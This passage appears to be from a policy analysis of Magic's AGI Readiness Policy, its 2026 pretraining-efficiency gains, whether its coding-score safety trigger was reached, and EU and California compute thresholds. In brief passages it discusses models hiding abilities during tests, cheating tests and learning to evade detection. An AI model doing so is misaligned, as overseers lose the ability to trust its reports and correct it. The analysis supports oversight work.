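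Magic's answer also assumes that people can trust the automated researchers, but none of the four red lines addresses this. The replication line covers what a model could do if someone told it to, not whether it would do alignment research honestly or hide its abilities during a test. Google DeepMind has exploratory thresholds for models that might undermine human control, and OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance in tests as an area for further research.

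Most companies are weak on measures against loss of control, for which Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 6%. Magic's omission matters more than it would for a company that keeps people in charge of its safety research, because Magic's case for building AGI safely depends on having its models do that research.

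## What Magic had built by late 2026, and whether the policy's trigger was met

Two years after the $320 million round, Magic had not released a model. It had published very little about its research until 8 September 2026, when it reported training results in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). The results are good enough that its newest model has probably passed the coding score at which the AGI Readiness Policy requires a full set of safety tests. Magic did not publish the model's score or the safety tests with these results.

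### From failed runs to an efficient recipe

In late 2024 Magic trained a small model with an architecture designed for long contexts, but its attempts to train bigger ones "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". In response, the team fixed bugs, made its infrastructure faster and more stable, and worked out how to adjust the training settings as models grow. It also got training in low-precision arithmetic, which uses less computing power, to work as well as training with 32-bit numbers.

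Magic then turned to efficiency, meaning a better model from the same amount of computing. It started with a few big ideas, but it credits its gains to tens of changes to the architecture, the training objective, the data and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters). Such gains multiply, so eighteen changes that each add 20% make training about 27 times more efficient. Many tricks that improve tiny models don't help large ones, so Magic tests each change on three models, the largest using 100 times the compute of the smallest. It keeps the change if the trend suggests it will help at full scale.

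Magic charts the efficiency of its recipe relative to V2, the version from late 2024, and compares it with three open-weight models, which anyone can download:

| Training recipe | Efficiency relative to V2 |
|---|---|
| Magic V2, late 2024 | 1 |
| Magic V3, early 2026 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.6 |
| Kimi K2, from Moonshot | 10 |
| Magic V4, July 2026 | about 21 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, from NVIDIA | 24 |
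| Magic V5, September 2026 | 505 |

The figure for V4 is the product of the gains Magic gives for the steps to V3 (1.9-fold) and V4 (11-fold). In early 2026, Magic still needed about five times as much compute as Moonshot's recipe to get the same result. By July it had passed DeepSeek and Moonshot and had almost caught up with NVIDIA. Nearly all of the 505-fold gain came in 2026.

V3 was also the largest run Magic reported, at 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training). If Magic's multipliers hold at smaller scales, the V5 recipe could produce a model as good as V3 with 1/266 of that compute, for less than $50,000.

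The full-scale runs account for little of the $515 million Magic raised. Its largest V5 run cost about $4 million, or $2.5 million per 10²⁴ FLOPs. At that price, all the runs Magic lists from V2 to V5 would cost about $20 million, or 4% of the total raised. The earlier runs probably cost more per operation because they used older chips. Even so, most of whatever Magic has spent must have gone on other things, such as salaries, experiments and failed runs.

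### How Magic measured the gain

The comparison uses base models, which have finished pretraining but had no further training. A base model's answers vary a lot with the wording of the prompt, so Magic measured how well each model predicts text it has not seen. The unit is bits per byte, which *Parameter Golf*, an account of a contest to train small language models, defines as follows:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(correct token) ÷ number of bytes in the text

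Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss for that token is 1 bit if the probability was 50%, and about 6.6 bits if it was 1%. Dividing by the number of bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

Magic used private code, recent research papers and worked solutions to private maths problems. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Code | Research papers | Maths solutions |
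|---|---|---|---|
| Magic V5, $0.5 million run | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic V5, $4 million run | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |

The $0.5 million run used about half the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and roughly matched DeepSeek V4 Pro. The $4 million run beat every open model on all three tests.

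To turn these scores into a difference in compute, Magic trained V5 at four sizes and fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's score to its training compute. It estimates compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, with a multiplication and an addition to make a prediction and four more operations to work out how to correct it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 48.85 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, therefore took 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by this estimate. Magic's curve reaches DeepSeek's score on code at about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, so Magic estimates its compute advantage at 48 times on code. Its estimates are 45 times for research papers and 127 times for maths solutions.

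Magic took some care to be fair to its rivals. It removed from the tests any document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data, and Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers, confirmed the open models' scores. Magic could not check whether the open models had been trained on any of the test material, but if they had, that would have raised their scores.

The multipliers are still much less precise than they look. The curve is fairly flat at this level, so a small change in score corresponds to a large change in compute. If DeepSeek had scored 0.198 on code instead of 0.202, a line drawn between Magic's two largest runs would put the advantage at about 19 times.

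Part of the advantage probably comes from specialization. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic is 120 times more efficient on computer science papers, 48 times on engineering, 29 times on physics and 21 times on mathematics. A better architecture or optimizer should help with every subject by similar amounts, so the spread suggests that Magic's choice of data matters a good deal. Magic says it gives less priority to subjects such as sport, local news and facts about notable people. The high figure for maths solutions may have another cause. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 wrote those solutions, and a model trained on similar AI-written solutions would predict them more easily.

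None of this compares Magic with the leading laboratories, because outsiders cannot access the base models behind Claude, Gemini and GPT. In April, *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) relayed an estimate that DeepSeek's model was three to six months behind the frontier. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark are respectively 2.5 and 3.3 times more efficient than Kimi K2. If so, V5 is still at least nine times more efficient than K3 or Muse Spark on the three main tests.

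### From prediction to useful work

To check whether good prediction leads to good problem-solving, Magic briefly trained V5 on maths with reinforcement learning. It then tested the model on 400 private competition problems, which it describes as harder than AIME, an American exam for strong high-school students. The larger V5 model solved 72% of them on the first attempt, compared with 75% for Kimi K3, 71% for Grok 4.6, 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

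The model passed 90% on the 2026 AIME, which is impressive given that its reinforcement learning had used only about 0.2% as much compute as its pretraining. It was still improving at that point. Magic presumes that its competitors used far more compute for reinforcement learning.

The same results show that better prediction does not reliably make a model more useful. The $0.5 million V5 model predicted text about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro but solved only 31% of the problems, compared with DeepSeek's 65%. Nemotron 3 Ultra predicted the maths solutions better than any other open model but solved only 27%, which Magic suggests was because NVIDIA's later training was weaker. A low score in bits per byte therefore indicates what a model could learn to do, but how much of that it can do depends on the later training.

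Working as a coding agent takes even more than solving maths problems. A maths problem states everything the solver needs and has an answer that a program can check. In real software work, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports, models still misjudge what the user wants, break unwritten constraints and fail to foresee the long-term effects of a change. The paper is by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Its benchmark grades solutions on criteria such as correctness, design and thoroughness, and gives zero to any that fail an essential requirement. GPT-6 Astra, which solved all of Magic's maths problems, scored only 42.8%, so V5's 72% is weak evidence of how well V5 would do as a software engineer.

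Prediction loss also averages over every token. Much of a program, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, is easy to predict, but a single wrong condition can make it useless. V5's lead over DeepSeek on code is 0.008 bits per byte. At three bytes per token, this is like raising the probability of each correct token from about 66% to 67%. Nobody can tell from the average whether the improvement came where bugs occur.

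Magic next plans to scale up reinforcement learning on long tasks, where its efficiency in pretraining may help it less. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model can learn something from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it learns one bit, which tells it whether it succeeded. V5 used just over 6,000 tokens on an average AIME problem. In pretraining, the same number of tokens of code would carry roughly 3,600 bits, at the 0.6 bits per token implied by Magic's scores. Feedback is even sparser on coding tasks that take hours, and the training method has to work out which of many steps deserve the credit, a problem Magic says it is working on.

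A better base model helps because it succeeds more often and so has more successful attempts to learn from. But long attempts are expensive to run, and the largest companies can afford many more of them.

### The missing LiveCodeBench score

Magic's post contains no LiveCodeBench result, so outsiders have to judge from indirect evidence whether a model has passed 50%. The most useful comparison is DeepSeek V4 Pro. It scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, according to devtake's *DeepSeek V4 lands*, which cites DeepSeek's technical report. That test is public, so some of the answers may have leaked into training data. Still, a model that can fix four-fifths of those problems should be able to solve more than half of LiveCodeBench's short, self-contained programming problems.

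V5 predicts code better than DeepSeek V4 Pro and did better on Magic's maths problems. Contest programming depends on much the same step-by-step reasoning as contest maths. The main doubt is whether V5 has learned to turn its reasoning into complete, working programs, since Magic reported reinforcement learning only on maths. A modest amount of training on code should teach it to do so, and Magic can't build a coding agent without such training. V5 has therefore probably passed 50% already. If not, it almost certainly will early in the next stage of training.

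V4 is harder to judge. By Magic's multipliers, it should be about as good as a V5 model trained with 8 × 10²² FLOPs, half the compute of the $0.5 million run. That larger run solved only 31% of the maths problems, so V4 could have been above or below the policy's threshold.

It is also unclear when the policy requires Magic to check the score, because "at the end of a training run" could mean after pretraining or after reinforcement learning. If pretraining counts as a run, Magic has to test a base model, and it argues in the post that such tests are unreliable. If the run ends only after reinforcement learning, Magic could do a great deal of training before the check. Under a sensible version of the rule, Magic would test the model after a short, standard course of training on code, much as it did with maths.

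### What the policy would require

If V5 has passed 50%, Magic's promise to add safety evaluations to the policy, or halt development until they are ready, now applies. Magic's plan to scale up reinforcement learning would be substantial further development on any ordinary reading. In a footnote to the post announcing that plan, Magic also promised an updated AGI Readiness Policy, but it did not say which would come first.

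Magic may well have been complying on 8 September. The policy does not require new evaluations on the day a training run ends, and V5 had only just finished training. Magic might also have finished its evaluations privately, which would avoid the halt, though it would still have to add them to the policy. Or its board might have raised the threshold, in which case the Seoul commitments would require Magic to explain this publicly.

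No updated policy, model release or new funding round appears to have followed by early December. Magic's recipe became 24 times more efficient between July and September, so much may have changed in the three months since. If Magic has been scaling up reinforcement learning throughout, with V5 above the threshold and no evaluations ready, it has broken the clearest promise in its policy. The public evidence can't settle this, because Magic has not disclosed V5's score, the state of its evaluations or how far the new training has gone.

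The planned update would at least address the right gaps, since it is to cover deployment gates, safety requirements during reinforcement learning and Magic's approach to alignment research. METR found no explicit conditions for halting deployment in the existing policy, which checks models only after a training run ends. Rules that apply during training matter more for an agent that acts over long periods, because it could do harm before there is a finished model to test.

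Magic also described some alignment work, including training against "narrowly elicited latent knowledge". Latent knowledge is what a model has learned but doesn't necessarily report, such as the fact that it passed a test by cheating. Magic doesn't explain the method, but the phrase suggests drawing out a specific piece of such knowledge and using it to correct the model. This would help with the problem of trusting automated researchers, which the existing policy doesn't address. The risk is that the model learns to evade detection and keeps cheating, so the method would need the robust theoretical properties that Magic says it wants from its techniques.

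### Below the legal thresholds

Some laws decide which models need extra scrutiny by how much compute went into training them. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. California's Senate Bill 53, as signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Magic's runs are below both:

| Model | Training FLOPs | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
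|---|---|---|---|
| Magic V3 | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 39% | 3.9% |
| Magic V4 | 1.91 × 10²⁴ | 19% | 1.9% |
| Magic V5, largest run | 1.63 × 10²⁴ | 16% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 9.7% |

Magic's most capable model used less than half the compute of V3, so ranking these models by compute puts them in the wrong order. If the 48-fold advantage on code holds at this level, DeepSeek would need about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match the largest V5 run, eight times the EU threshold. Even with the lower multiplier of 19, it would need three times the threshold. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one company trained its model more efficiently.

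Magic could train much larger models before reaching the thresholds. At V5's price per FLOP, a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs would cost about $25 million and one of 10²⁶ about $250 million. The larger run would take nearly half of the money Magic has raised, so the company may never train a model large enough for the California law to cover.

Compute thresholds have advantages. A regulator can apply one before a model exists, and a company can't lower its compute figure by testing badly. The largest laboratories can combine efficient training methods with far more hardware, so the most capable models will probably stay above the line. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold. But a small, efficient company can reach capabilities that recently required a much larger training run, and the legal duties won't automatically apply to it.

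Magic's policy uses a coding score, so a developer cannot avoid it by training an equally capable model with less compute. In that respect it is better designed for a company like Magic than the compute thresholds are, but it is much harder to enforce. The California law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, according to the provisions METR reproduces. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This reporting requirement would suit Magic particularly well, because it wants to automate its own research, but it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the compute threshold.
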